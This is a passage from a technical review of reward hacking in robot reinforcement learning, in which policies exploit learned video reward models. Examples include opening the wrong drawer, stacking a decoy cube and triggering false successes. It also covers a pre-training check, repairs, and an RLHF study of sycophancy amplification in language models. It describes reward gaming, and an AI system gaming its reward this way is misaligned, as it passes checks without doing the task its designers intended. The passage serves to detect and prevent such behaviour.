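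- **Each kind of failure.** Useful categories include acting on the wrong object, dropping the object, stopping just short of the goal and achieving nothing. Successful episodes with unwanted side effects, such as opening a second drawer, need their own count.
- **Proxy score.** The average should be reported separately for successes and for each kind of failure. A rising overall average is normal, and Robometer's score rose by 0.06 even when Luo and colleagues trained the robot on true completion.
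- **Episode length.** The log should also record whether each episode ended because of the true success test, the reward model or the time limit.
- **Sampled videos.** A random sample shows typical behaviour, while the highest-scoring episodes show what the reward favours most.

Reviewing the highest-scoring videos is an easy way to find an exploit, though only a random sample can show how common it is. Luo and colleagues ranked 20,992 episodes from the second starting policy and the policies trained from it. Only 17% were wrong-object failures, but these made up 13 of the 16 episodes that Robometer scored highest. A random sample of 16 would contain about three.

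About 200 test episodes before training and 200 after would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant change if the wrong-object failure rate rose from 14% to 25%. These 400 episodes are far fewer than the 5,040 in one drawer training run, so a person could label them where no simulator state exists.

The table shows the typical pattern for each exploit. Stalling and loops come mainly from how the designer converts progress into reward, but they appear in the same logs as the other exploits.

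| Exploit | Success rate | Proxy score | Episode length | Failures and videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on the wrong object | Can rise | Rises | Shorter if the reward model ends episodes | The robot completes the action on another object |
| Over-optimisation | Falls, sometimes after a rise | Keeps rising | Depends on the behaviour | One kind of failure often takes over |
| Triggering a false success | Low or flat | Rises | Shorter if the reward model ends episodes | The video ends at a grasp or with the object in mid-air |
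| Imitating the motion | Low or flat | Rises during the motion | Runs to the time limit | The robot never touches the object |
| Stalling | Low or flat | Stays high | Runs to the time limit | The robot waits close to the goal |
| Going in loops | Low or flat | Total reward grows with time | Runs to the time limit | The robot repeats and undoes the same step |

A robot can have a low success rate without exploiting the reward. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes true success from *perceived success*, which is success as scored by the reward model. High perceived success with low true success indicates an exploit. If both are low, the robot has probably not found any behaviour that the model rewards, and the designer should check whether the learning signal is too weak.

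Both problems matter when a robot starts with random actions and has no true success signal. Schroeder and colleagues tested this setting on 40 tasks. Training with their own reward model, which writes out its reasoning about the video before scoring progress, led to success on 24 tasks, compared with fewer than 10 for other strong models, including GPT-5. A robot can therefore learn some tasks from a learned reward alone, without a pretrained policy, but how many it learns depends heavily on the reward model.

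Episodes can get shorter because the robot is completing the task faster, or because it is getting the reward model to register success without completing the task. To tell which, a designer can check what share of the episodes that the reward model ended as successes were real successes. If that share falls as episodes get shorter, the robot is getting better at triggering false successes.

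## Checking a reward model before training against it

Researchers usually test a reward model on recorded attempts before training against it, because discovering its weaknesses through training uses a lot of resources. But a model can do well on all the common tests and still reward a robot for opening the wrong drawer. It is better to check which of the starting policy's failures the model scores highly, which takes only a few hundred episodes.

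### The usual offline tests

The easiest test, which Liu and colleagues used for TimeRewarder, measures how closely the model's scores correlate with the order of the frames in a successful video. A model that tracked only elapsed time would get a perfect correlation of 1. Lee and colleagues note that OpenGVL, a leaderboard that uses this kind of test, has only six tasks and only successful demonstrations.

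*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between the model's score r̂ and the correct label r:

MAE = (|r̂₁ − r₁| + … + |r̂ₙ − rₙ|)/n

In favourable conditions, a reward model's accuracy on new episodes predicts training results well. While designing RoboReward, Lee and colleagues saved a reward model at several stages of its training and measured each version's error on new episodes. They then used each version to train robots on three simulated tasks. The versions' accuracy and the robots' success correlated at 0.83. These conditions were favourable because all the versions came from one model, so their errors probably shrank together, whereas different reward models can make different kinds of error.

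The result also depends on how the labels define progress. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used labels that rise with progress and fall after a collision, a missed grasp or a dropped object. Its own model had an error of 0.081, compared with 0.230 for RoboReward-8B and 0.366 for Robometer. Robometer also did worse than its base model, a general vision-language model with an error of 0.289. Robometer learned from labels that rise steadily with time, so part of its error probably reflects a different definition of progress.

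A reward model with a lower error did not always guide the robot better either. In another of Fang and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot tried 28 actions at each step and took the highest-scoring one. On average, it got closer to the target object with the smaller version of RoboReward than with the larger one, although the larger one had the lower error.

An average error also doesn't show how the errors are distributed across episodes. Suppose one model scores every episode 0.1 too low, while another scores 90% of episodes perfectly but gives the other 10%, all complete failures, a score of 1 instead of 0. Both have an average error of 0.1, but only the second model gives failures the full reward.

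Researchers can check a reward model that acts as a success detector by measuring its *precision*, the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, and its *recall*, the share of real successes that it accepted. Wang and colleagues tested two detectors on about 10,000 simulated attempts in each of LIBERO's four task groups. To reduce false positives, they asked the vision-language model Qwen3-VL for five judgements of each video and accepted the attempt only if at least four were positive. The table shows the results for two of the groups.

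| Task group | Qwen3-VL precision | Qwen3-VL recall | Robometer precision | Robometer recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 90.6% | 91.8% | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| Goal | 61.1% | 24.5% | 27.5% | 8.9% |

Policy training gave mixed results on the Goal tasks, even though Robometer looks much worse than Qwen3-VL for them. In a world model trained on no data from these tasks, success rose by 9.6 points with Robometer and 4.6 with Qwen3-VL. In a world model also trained on ten demonstrations, it rose by 1.0 points with Robometer and 6.0 with Qwen3-VL. The detectors' input during policy training was generated video instead of the simulator's images, which may explain part of the mismatch.

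Precision also depends on the policy, because failures make up more of the accepted episodes when successes are rare.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC needs no threshold and is unaffected by how common successes are, but it depends on which kinds of failure the test contains.

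### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Some researchers have tried to compare a learned reward with the true one directly, without training a policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC. It first removes any potential-based shaping from both rewards, since shaping does not change the best policies. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions, or single steps from one state to another:

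distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Two rewards that differ only in shaping and scale have a distance of 0, and the maximum distance is 1. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true return a robot can lose by optimising the learned reward, provided the chosen transitions cover what the best policies do. This limit is loose because it multiplies the distance by 16/(1 − γ), which is 1,600 when γ = 0.99, and by further factors for coverage and the size of the rewards.

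EPIC can be unreliable for learned rewards because it removes shaping by scoring random pairs of states, many of which no robot could move between in one step. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). A reward model was not trained on such transitions, so its scores for them mean little.

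On a simulated reaching task, a reward model trained on preferences had a slightly smaller EPIC distance from the true reward (0.165) than one trained to copy reward values (0.182). But policies trained on the preference model had an average return of 32.8, compared with 82.3 for policies trained on the other model. DARD, a distance proposed by Wulfe and colleagues, uses a model of the environment to score only transitions that are at least roughly possible, and it ranked the two reward models correctly.

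DARD becomes sensitive to noise when all the transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward. Wulfe and colleagues warn that this happens in robotics with short time steps and smooth rewards, a description that fits many progress rewards. Both methods also need a true reward for comparison, so a designer can use them if a simulator provides one. Because they average over many transitions, they can miss a serious error that affects only a small share of transitions.

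### A good average can hide a bad failure

*Robometer* reports that in offline tests its model was on average 14% better than earlier models at ranking attempts and 32% better at separating successes from weaker attempts. The model also did well when Luo and colleagues used it to score 512 episodes from the starting policy for their main drawer experiments, with an AUROC of 0.850 for successes against all failures.

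The failures, however, were of two very different kinds. There were 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, most of which made little progress. Robometer easily separated successes from the other failures, with an AUROC of 0.914, but barely separated them from wrong-object failures, with an AUROC of 0.539. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two:

AUROC(all failures) = λ × AUROC(wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(other failures)

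Here λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, which is 72/424, or 0.17:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

The formula is exact because AUROC is the share of success–failure pairs that the model orders correctly. Wrong-object failures appear in 17% of those pairs, so the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76 even if all of these failures had outscored every success. In episodes from the second starting policy and the policies trained from it, Robometer usually ranked wrong-object failures above successes (AUROC 0.372), yet its overall AUROC was 0.813.

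Rescoring the same episodes with a different instruction helps to explain the weak separation. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a common test of whether a model judges the requested task or merely responds to movement. Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 drawer episodes from the starting policy and six trained policies, changing only the instruction.

| Instruction | Mean score when the robot opened the middle drawer | Mean score of wrong-object failures (upper drawer) |
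|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Robometer distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but not one drawer from another. When the instruction named the top drawer, it gave higher scores to episodes in which the robot opened the middle one. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. A test that only swapped in unrelated instructions would have missed the problem.

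Calculating AUROC separately for each kind of failure would have exposed this weakness, but it does not predict the effect of training. Robometer ranked successes slightly above wrong-object failures (AUROC 0.539), and training still made both more common. Predicting the increase in wrong-object failures requires comparing them with everything else the policy does.

### Which outcomes training makes more common

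Suppose the starting policy produces episode i with probability pᵢ, and the episode's reward is rᵢ. Training chooses new probabilities qᵢ that raise the average reward without moving too far from the old ones. A standard way to write this is to maximise

Σ qᵢrᵢ − β Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the starting policy, and β sets the penalty for it, so a small β means strong optimisation. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivative with respect to every qᵢ has the same value c at the maximum:

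rᵢ − β log(qᵢ/pᵢ) − β = c

Solving for qᵢ gives

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(rᵢ/β)/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each episode's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results.

Under weak optimisation, r/β is small and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. If an outcome has a mean reward of r̄₁ and all episodes together have a mean of r̄, the outcome's share is multiplied by about

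(1 + r̄₁/β)/(1 + r̄/β) ≈ 1 + (r̄₁ − r̄)/β

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean. It does not have to outscore success.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives this condition for language models that agree with users' false beliefs. Weak optimisation increases agreement if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. The paper also shows that the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the starting model agrees. Under this formula, weak optimisation can make a behaviour more common only if the starting model already shows it.

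For the drawer, the starting policy's mean Robometer score was 0.32. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, so the other failures averaged about 0.18. The table applies the formula with an illustrative value of 1/β = 2.

| Outcome | Starting share | Mean score | exp(2 × score) | Share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30% |
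| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% |

The values in the fifth column add up to 2.081, and dividing each by this total gives the new shares. Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common, and low-scoring failures become less common, as in the real training runs.

This calculation gives every episode in a class the same score. Luo and colleagues instead reweighted the 512 episodes individually, choosing β so that the average reward rose as much as it had in training. The table compares the resulting changes with the measured ones, in percentage points.

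| Starting policy and reward | Success, predicted | Success, measured | Wrong-object failures, predicted | Wrong-object failures, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main policy, Robometer | +9.7 | +10.0 | +7.2 | +10.2 |
| Main policy, true completion | +14.3 | +14.5 | −2.5 | +1.9 |
| Second policy, Robometer | +4.1 | +8.4 | +3.9 | +3.8 |

The predicted sizes of the changes depend on the reward gain from training, so a designer could not have calculated them beforehand. The predicted direction under weak optimisation depends only on the mean scores. This direction was correct for both outcomes under Robometer, but the small rise in wrong-object failures under true completion could be due to chance. The formula is only approximate for these runs because training also produced behaviour that the starting policy had not shown.

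### When only the highest scores matter

Stronger optimisation may not solve the drawer problem, because scores vary within each class and a small β gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring episodes. If every success scored 0.64 and every wrong-object failure scored 0.61, wrong-object failures would peak at about 37% of episodes and eventually give way to successes as optimisation got stronger.

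Suppose every success scores 0.64, while wrong-object failures still average 0.61 but are split evenly between scores of 0.90 and 0.32. At 1/β = 20, each episode that scores 0.90 gets exp(20 × 0.26), or about 181, times the weight of a success. This over-optimisation would reduce successes and leave wrong-object failures outnumbering them by about 74 to 1, despite the failures' lower average score.

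The same thing can happen without training if a system generates N attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that, when ties are negligible, this multiplies an attempt's probability by N × Uᴺ⁻¹, where U is the share of attempts that score no higher. With N = 16, an attempt at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, while an average one is almost never kept.

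The formula also fits the frozen-policy experiments, where training only chose among 24 noise sequences. Luo and colleagues compared predicted and measured changes in 26 settings across both tasks and two reward models. The rank correlation was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success, although they again chose β to match the gain in reward.

One measure that needs no β is the gap between the mean score of wrong-object failures and the overall mean score. Across the five drawer runs with Robometer, this gap correlated at 0.80 with the increase in wrong-object failures, while the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures correlated with it at 0.10. With only five runs, neither correlation is precise.

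### Predicting the result of the stacking task

An outcome does not always compete with everything else the policy does. In the stacking task, the policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the wrong cube (the decoy), and it chose a cube mostly by position. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the correct cube, 74% of the policy's stacks in one scene used the cube in the upper position. After Luo and colleagues swapped the cubes, 78% did.

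Training can easily change which position such a policy usually picks from. When it does, stacks of one cube replace stacks of the other, so the trade-off is mainly between correct and wrong-object stacks, and the relevant comparison is between their mean scores. Robometer scored stacks higher when they were made with the cube in the lower position, so the predictions differed between placements.

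| Target position | Decoy | Mean score, wrong cube | Mean score, correct cube | Mean score, all episodes | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Near-red | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Lower | Near-red | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.34 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Upper | Near-red or blue | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.30 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

Luo and colleagues made all three predictions before training, and all were correct. In the placement where wrong-object stacks rose to 69%, training on true success eliminated them, so the task itself was learnable. In the other two placements, training on Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%. Swapping the two cubes was therefore enough to determine whether the policy learned the task or the wrong behaviour from the same reward model.

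In the last placement, the policy trained with both decoy colours and used a single position preference for both. Robometer scored the target much higher than the blue decoy, and this outweighed the higher scores it gave to the lower position. The near-red decoy's share of the stacks fell, as the pooled comparison predicted. Applying the formula to each colour separately would have predicted a rise.

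Comparing wrong-object stacks with all episodes would have predicted an increase in all three placements and been wrong about two of them. Choosing the correct comparison requires knowing how the policy chooses between the cubes, which Luo and colleagues could determine from the starting policy's behaviour.

### The four-step check

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a procedure that a designer can follow before training:

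1. **Run the starting policy** once on the test episodes.
2. **Label each episode** as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. **Score every episode** with the reward that training will use.
4. **Compare the mean scores.** The reward fails the check if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the episodes they compete with. On the drawer task these are all the episodes, and on the stacking task they are the correct stacks.

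The check took between 120 and 512 episodes in the experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. That is few enough for a person to label if no simulator is available. The number of wrong-object failures matters more than the total number of episodes, because a mean based on only a handful of those failures is unreliable.

For a dense reward, the score in step 3 should be the return of the whole episode, including the effects of penalties and early endings. Luo and colleagues calculated this for Robometer's published recipe and rescaled the returns to between 0 and 1. Wrong-object failures averaged 0.70, higher than the 0.63 average for all episodes, so the recipe failed the check.

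The table shows the drawer results for the existing reward models. The last column gives the increase in wrong-object failures under each model minus the increase under a true reward, in percentage points.

| Reward | Starting policy | Mean score, wrong-object failures | Mean score, all episodes | Predicted before training? | Extra wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | Main | 0.61 | 0.32 | No | 9.2 |
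| RoboReward-8B | Main | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 9.7 |
| Robometer's published recipe | Main | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 9.2 |
| Robometer | Second | 0.70 | 0.34 | No | 5.3 |

The procedure gave the right answer in all nine studies, including the three stacking placements and two studies of a repaired reward. The repaired reward passed the check and caused no extra wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues made seven of the nine predictions before training, three of an increase and four of no increase. Guessing would get all seven right less than 1% of the time, but the studies are not independent because they share tasks, starting policies and reward models.

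The check indicates the direction of a reward's effect but not its size. The gap in mean scores was 0.07 for Robometer's recipe and 0.29 for its success score, yet both rewards led to 9.2 points of extra failures. The two rewards use different scales, so their gaps are not directly comparable.

### Where the check may fail

All nine studies used two simulated tasks, policies trained for those tasks and one kind of failure. Luo and colleagues also scored 120 videos of the starting policy on the real robot. Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all episodes, so it failed the check there too. But only ten videos showed a wrong-object failure, and no policy was trained on the physical robot, so this did not test whether the check predicts the results of real-world training.

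The designer also has to decide in advance which kinds of failure to label separately. If Luo and colleagues had labelled the drawer episodes only as successes or failures, the failures would have averaged 0.25, below the overall mean of 0.32, and Robometer would have passed the check.

The designer can look for failures that don't yet have a category by watching the starting policy's failed episodes that score above the overall mean. Where all episodes compete, the formula predicts that any group of failures with an above-average score will become more common under weak optimisation. If several of these videos show the same mistake, the designer can add it as a category and repeat the comparison.

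Watching the videos cannot reveal a failure that the starting policy never produces. This is especially a problem if the policy starts with random actions, because it may not open any drawer in the first few hundred episodes. A designer could deliberately record likely mistakes, for example by guiding the arm to the wrong drawer, and see how the reward model scores them. Repeating the check during training would also catch failures that appear later.

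## Repairing a reward that fails the check

A lasting repair has to change the reward. Stopping training early or keeping the policy close to where it started only slows the exploitation, because the failure still receives the same score.

### Why gentler training is not enough

In the formula that predicts which outcomes grow, β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Under weak optimisation, an outcome with starting share p and mean reward r̄₁ changes its share by about p(r̄₁ − r̄)/β, where r̄ is the mean over all episodes. A larger β shrinks every change by the same factor, so it cancels when one change is divided by another. With Robometer's scores on the drawer task, the increase in wrong-object failures divided by the increase in successes is

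(0.141 × 0.29)/(0.172 × 0.32) = 0.74

Each extra percentage point of success therefore adds about 0.74 points of wrong-object failures, no matter how strong the penalty is. After full training, the measured ratio was about 1.

Stopping early involves the same trade. Luo and colleagues tested the policies trained from their second starting policy at four points during training, and measured how far each had moved:

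| Training completed | KL divergence per decision | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 50% | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 75% | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 100% | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Luo and colleagues corrected the reward using outcome labels. The policies then moved slightly further (2.38), but success rose by 15.5 points and wrong-object failures did not increase, so which behaviours earned high reward mattered more than how far the policies moved.

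Staying close to the starting policy also has a drawback when that policy is weak. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that a strong penalty keeps the policy near poor behaviour, while a weak one lets it exploit the reward. There may be no penalty strength that avoids both problems.

Early stopping does help with over-optimisation, if the designer tracks true success and keeps the policy from its peak.

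### Putting the other objects back

On the drawer task, Robometer rewards the robot for moving a drawer that the instruction did not name. Luo and colleagues removed that reward by changing the images. After each episode, they restored the simulator to its state at each of the eight scored frames, returned every unnamed object to its initial position and rendered the frame again. Robometer then scored the new frames with the original instruction. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new images showed its arm in the same place but the drawer in its initial position.

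This *re-rendering* needs no labels and no retraining of the reward model. On the starting policy's drawer episodes, it cut the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. The mean score of successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. In the stacking placement where Robometer had increased wrong-object stacks, the mean score of those stacks fell from 0.67 to 0.01.

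Luo and colleagues then trained three policies on each task with the re-rendered reward. For the robot results, they tested the three drawer policies on the real arm.

| Test | Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | None (starting policy) | 19% | 20% |
| Stacking | Re-rendered Robometer | 82% | 0% |
| Drawer, simulated | Robometer | +10.0 points | +10.2 points |
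| Drawer, simulated | Re-rendered Robometer | +14.1 points | +1.9 points |
| Drawer, real robot | Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Drawer, real robot | Re-rendered Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

On the simulated drawer, the results were almost identical to those from training on true completion. The hardware comparison is a little weaker because Luo and colleagues ran the re-rendered policies after the other trials instead of alternating the two.

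Luo and colleagues ran two controls, one to test a simpler explanation and one to test a simpler remedy. In the first, they rendered the final state again without moving anything back. The three stacking policies ended with 47 to 91 wrong-object stacks in 128 episodes, so a second rendering alone does not help. In the second, they gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. This failed on the drawer task because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer. Training with the rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

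Changing the instruction did not work either. Robometer's score for "open the top drawer" was subtracted from its score for "open the middle drawer" to isolate the right drawer. The difference averaged −0.07 for successes and +0.02 for wrong-object failures, so the failures scored higher on average.

Re-rendering needs a simulator throughout training, although the finished policy can run on a real robot. A designer with a simulator can often write a success test instead, and re-rendering did no better than such a test here. The advantage of re-rendering is that the designer only has to specify which objects the instruction refers to.

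Showing every unnamed object back in place in the images also hides side effects, so a robot that completes the task but knocks over a cup is not penalised. If the task requires moving an obstacle, putting the obstacle back in the images might place it inside the robot's arm.

### Supplying the missing failures

Luo and colleagues also tried a repair that uses labels. They trained a small classifier on 384 labelled episodes of the drawer task, 91 of them successes, to predict success from features from the policy's own cameras. When they trained from the second starting policy with the classifier's output as the only reward, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures fell by 1.2 points. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score worked about equally well, so Robometer added no measurable benefit.

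The simulator supplied these labels, but a person could label 384 episodes from a real robot. The examples need to include the exploit. These did, because some came from policies trained earlier on learned rewards. The main drawback is that each task needs its own classifier.

A general reward model needs a much wider range of failures. Fang and colleagues generated them for DenseReward by interfering with a simulated robot's motion planner, which divides a task into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing:

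| Event | How the researchers caused it | Progress label |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Turned off collision avoidance | Rises, then falls after the impact |
| Missed grasp | Shifted the target of the grasp | Rises, then falls after the attempt |
| Dropped object | Added random rotations while the robot carried it | Rises, then falls after the drop |
| Recovery | Caused a collision, then planned a clear path | Falls at the collision, then rises again |

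Small random movements were also added to some attempts, which were given lower scores for inefficiency. Automatic checks discarded physically invalid episodes. The simulator produced 12,000 episodes, and existing datasets brought the total to 27,000.

The resulting model had an average error of 0.044 on LIBERO but 0.259 on DROID, a collection of real-robot recordings. RoboReward-8B had a larger error on DROID, at 0.484.

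For reinforcement learning on LIBERO, Fang and colleagues added the progress score to the true success signal, scaling the score so that progress rewards totalled at most about 1 per episode. This worked as well as or better than the success signal alone, but it doesn't show whether a policy could exploit the progress score without a true success signal.

DenseReward's failure types also omit acting on the wrong object. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on examples of the same action on another object in the scene. Fang and colleagues' planner could probably produce such examples if given the wrong target, but this repair remains untested.

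### Withholding reward when the match is poor

A designer can also leave the model's errors uncorrected and give reward only for scores that seem reliable. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with one successful demonstration of the task. Its model was trained to compare short video clips using ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, with no robot data.

The method divides the demonstration into overlapping clips, each with a progress value based on its position. During training, it finds the clip that best matches the robot's recent frames. The robot receives a reward of 1 if the match is good enough and the clip's progress value exceeds the previous highest value. Otherwise it receives 0 from the model, and the progress estimate does not change.

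The threshold for a good match, called the *confidence gate*, differs between clips. Yang, Wang and colleagues compare the demonstration with itself to find the highest score mⱼ that each clip j can attract, then subtract a fixed allowance:

threshold for clip j = mⱼ − 0.5

If a clip's highest score is 3.0, a robot clip scoring 2.7 passes and one scoring 2.2 fails, even if it is the best match available. This requires no failed attempts or separate uncertainty model.

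In a test on one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth, the failure collected half as much reward as the success with the gate and 1.89 times as much without it. With Robometer's scores and the same rule of rewarding only new highs, the failure collected 88% as much as the success. One pair of attempts is too few to measure how often the effect occurs. In simulation, where the robots also received the true success signal, removing the gate or making it very strict reduced performance on both tasks tested.

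Yang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained policy on real robots, using 90 training episodes per task. The table shows how many of 30 test attempts succeeded.

| Task | Starting policy | Success signal | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Folding clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

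RARM's lead was largest on folding clothes, where complete successes were rare. Robometer did worse than the success signal when the robot passed an object between its arms.

Rewarding only new highs in progress prevents the robot from earning reward by waiting or going in circles. But every new high earns the same amount, so a robot that passes through 20 clips in order receives 20, while one that takes a shortcut and skips every other clip receives 10. The rule can therefore favour copying the demonstration over a faster solution. It also doesn't penalise lost progress, which makes a separate reward for finishing important.

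In one simulated task, RARM still worked when the demonstration showed an object of a different colour, shape and texture. That tolerance is useful, but it could let the gate accept a robot handling the wrong object. Repetitive tasks are another weakness, as they are for TimeRewarder.

### Asking only whether the task is done

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, argue that vision-language models are better at answering questions about images than at producing exact progress scores. Their method, VLMeg, therefore uses such a model only to judge success, and only after filtering the evidence:

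1. A video generator, adapted with three to five expert videos, produces a video of the task succeeding from the current starting scene.
2. A small network compares every camera frame from the robot's attempt with the last part of that video.
3. If no frame reaches a similarity of 0.95, the attempt receives no success reward and the vision-language model is not called.
4. Otherwise, the model sees the instruction, the first frame, the robot's most similar frame and the final generated frame, and answers yes or no.

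Tests on closing a tap show why the filtering matters. The model judged 100% of examples correctly with reference images and 42% without them. It recognised only 20% of successes when the robot's arm was far from the expert's position, but judged every success and failure correctly when the arm was close.

A yes-or-no reward is still sparse, so Liu, Jiang and colleagues add a dense reward for resembling the generated video. Robots trained from scratch with their method, VLMeg, and no true success signal outperformed those trained with five other learned rewards, including RoboReward and Robometer, on all 12 Meta-World tasks. VLMeg also worked on three real-robot tasks, where people intervened during training to help the robot.

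Removing any of the main parts made learning worse. With only the dense reward, the robot could earn a high reward by copying the expert's arm movements without completing the task. Judging the final frame of every attempt led to more calls to the judge, GPT-5.5, and less accurate answers. Replacing GPT-5.5 with a smaller open model also reduced success substantially, so the method depends on a capable judge.

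Choosing the most similar frame creates a possible exploit. If a robot briefly puts an object in the right place and then knocks it away, the chosen frame may show a success that did not last. If the final state matters, the designer could require a second judgement based on a clear view of the end of the attempt.

### Correcting the reward with human comparisons

When the designer cannot describe the fault in advance, people can reveal it by comparing attempts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the original reward and learn a correction g:

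new reward = original reward + g

The method trains a policy on the current reward, then pairs that policy's attempts with attempts from a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few demonstrations. People choose the better attempt in each pair, and the method then updates g and trains the policy again.

The same choice can often be explained by two different corrections. Suppose the original reward gives 0.7 to an attempt that opens the wrong drawer and 0.6 to one that opens the right drawer. Adding 0.3 to the second or subtracting 0.3 from the first would put the right drawer ahead by 0.2. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour subtraction, because most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too generous. Their loss has three parts:

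L = L(preference) + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

L(preference) makes the new reward agree with people's choices. L⁺ discourages corrections to pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly. L⁻ discourages changes to the preferred attempt in pairs that the original reward ranked wrongly. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink over time, so the method can still raise a reward that was too low.

The reference policy matters because an agent that exploits a flawed reward can stop exploring. In one of the test environments, an agent must water all the tomatoes in a grid world. Visiting a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered, and the original reward depends on how the tomatoes look. An agent that has found the sprinkler has little reason to go anywhere else. If people see only its attempts, they can only compare sprinkler visits with each other and cannot show that watering is better. A reference policy that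 waters just some of the tomatoes gives them real watering to compare with those visits.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their method with several others on the grid world and on simulations of traffic, insulin dosing and pandemic policy. The other methods included learning a reward from scratch and learning a correction from only the current policy's attempts. Their method matched or beat all the others within the number of comparisons allowed, and its policies outperformed the reference policies in every environment.

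The tests used no physical robots, and a program generated the preferences from the true reward. Real people would make different errors. The repeated policy training would also take a lot of robot time. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually worsened performance, so a repaired reward still needs monitoring.

For the drawer, the starting policy could serve as the reference, and the episodes labelled for the check could supply the first comparisons. The correction would still need an input that distinguishes the two drawers. If it used the same poor image features as the original reward, more comparisons might not help.

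### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) presents a method that needs neither labels nor comparisons. It assumes that the true reward has a correlation of ρ with the proxy on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Many rewards satisfy this condition, and the method trains a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them.

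Let P be the new policy's average proxy reward, rescaled so that the reference policy's rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let D be the chi-squared divergence, which measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. The worst-case average reward is then

ρP − √(1 − ρ²) × √(D − P²)

The first term is the gain that the proxy supports. The second is a penalty for changes in behaviour that the gain in proxy reward does not account for. If P is 1 and D is 5, then ρ = 0.9 gives 0.9 − 0.436 × 2 ≈ 0.03, slightly better than the reference policy's 0. With ρ = 0.4, the result is 0.4 − 0.917 × 2 ≈ −1.43, so the method would reject the change.

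Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan had earlier penalised D without subtracting P². Liu, Sun and Zheng tested their policies on traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, the tomato grid world and a language model, but not on a robot arm. Their policies had better worst-case returns and remained competitive on the true reward.

The correlation limits the true reward only where the reference policy goes. Elsewhere the worst case can be arbitrarily bad, so the method discourages new behaviour whether it is an exploit or a useful skill. The designer also has to choose ρ without knowing the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values, and those they selected ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

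Worst-case training would not solve the drawer problem by itself. Its formula uses only the proxy reward and the change in behaviour, so it treats successes and wrong-drawer failures identically if they are equally common and have the same score. It can make a policy more cautious, but identifying the right drawer requires new information.

### Matching the repair to the exploit

Some exploits come from how the designer converted progress into reward, and can be fixed without changing the reward model. For the others, the designer should give the model the information it lacks. In both cases, the designer should rerun the check on the repaired reward before training.

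| Exploit | Repair to try first | What it needs | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
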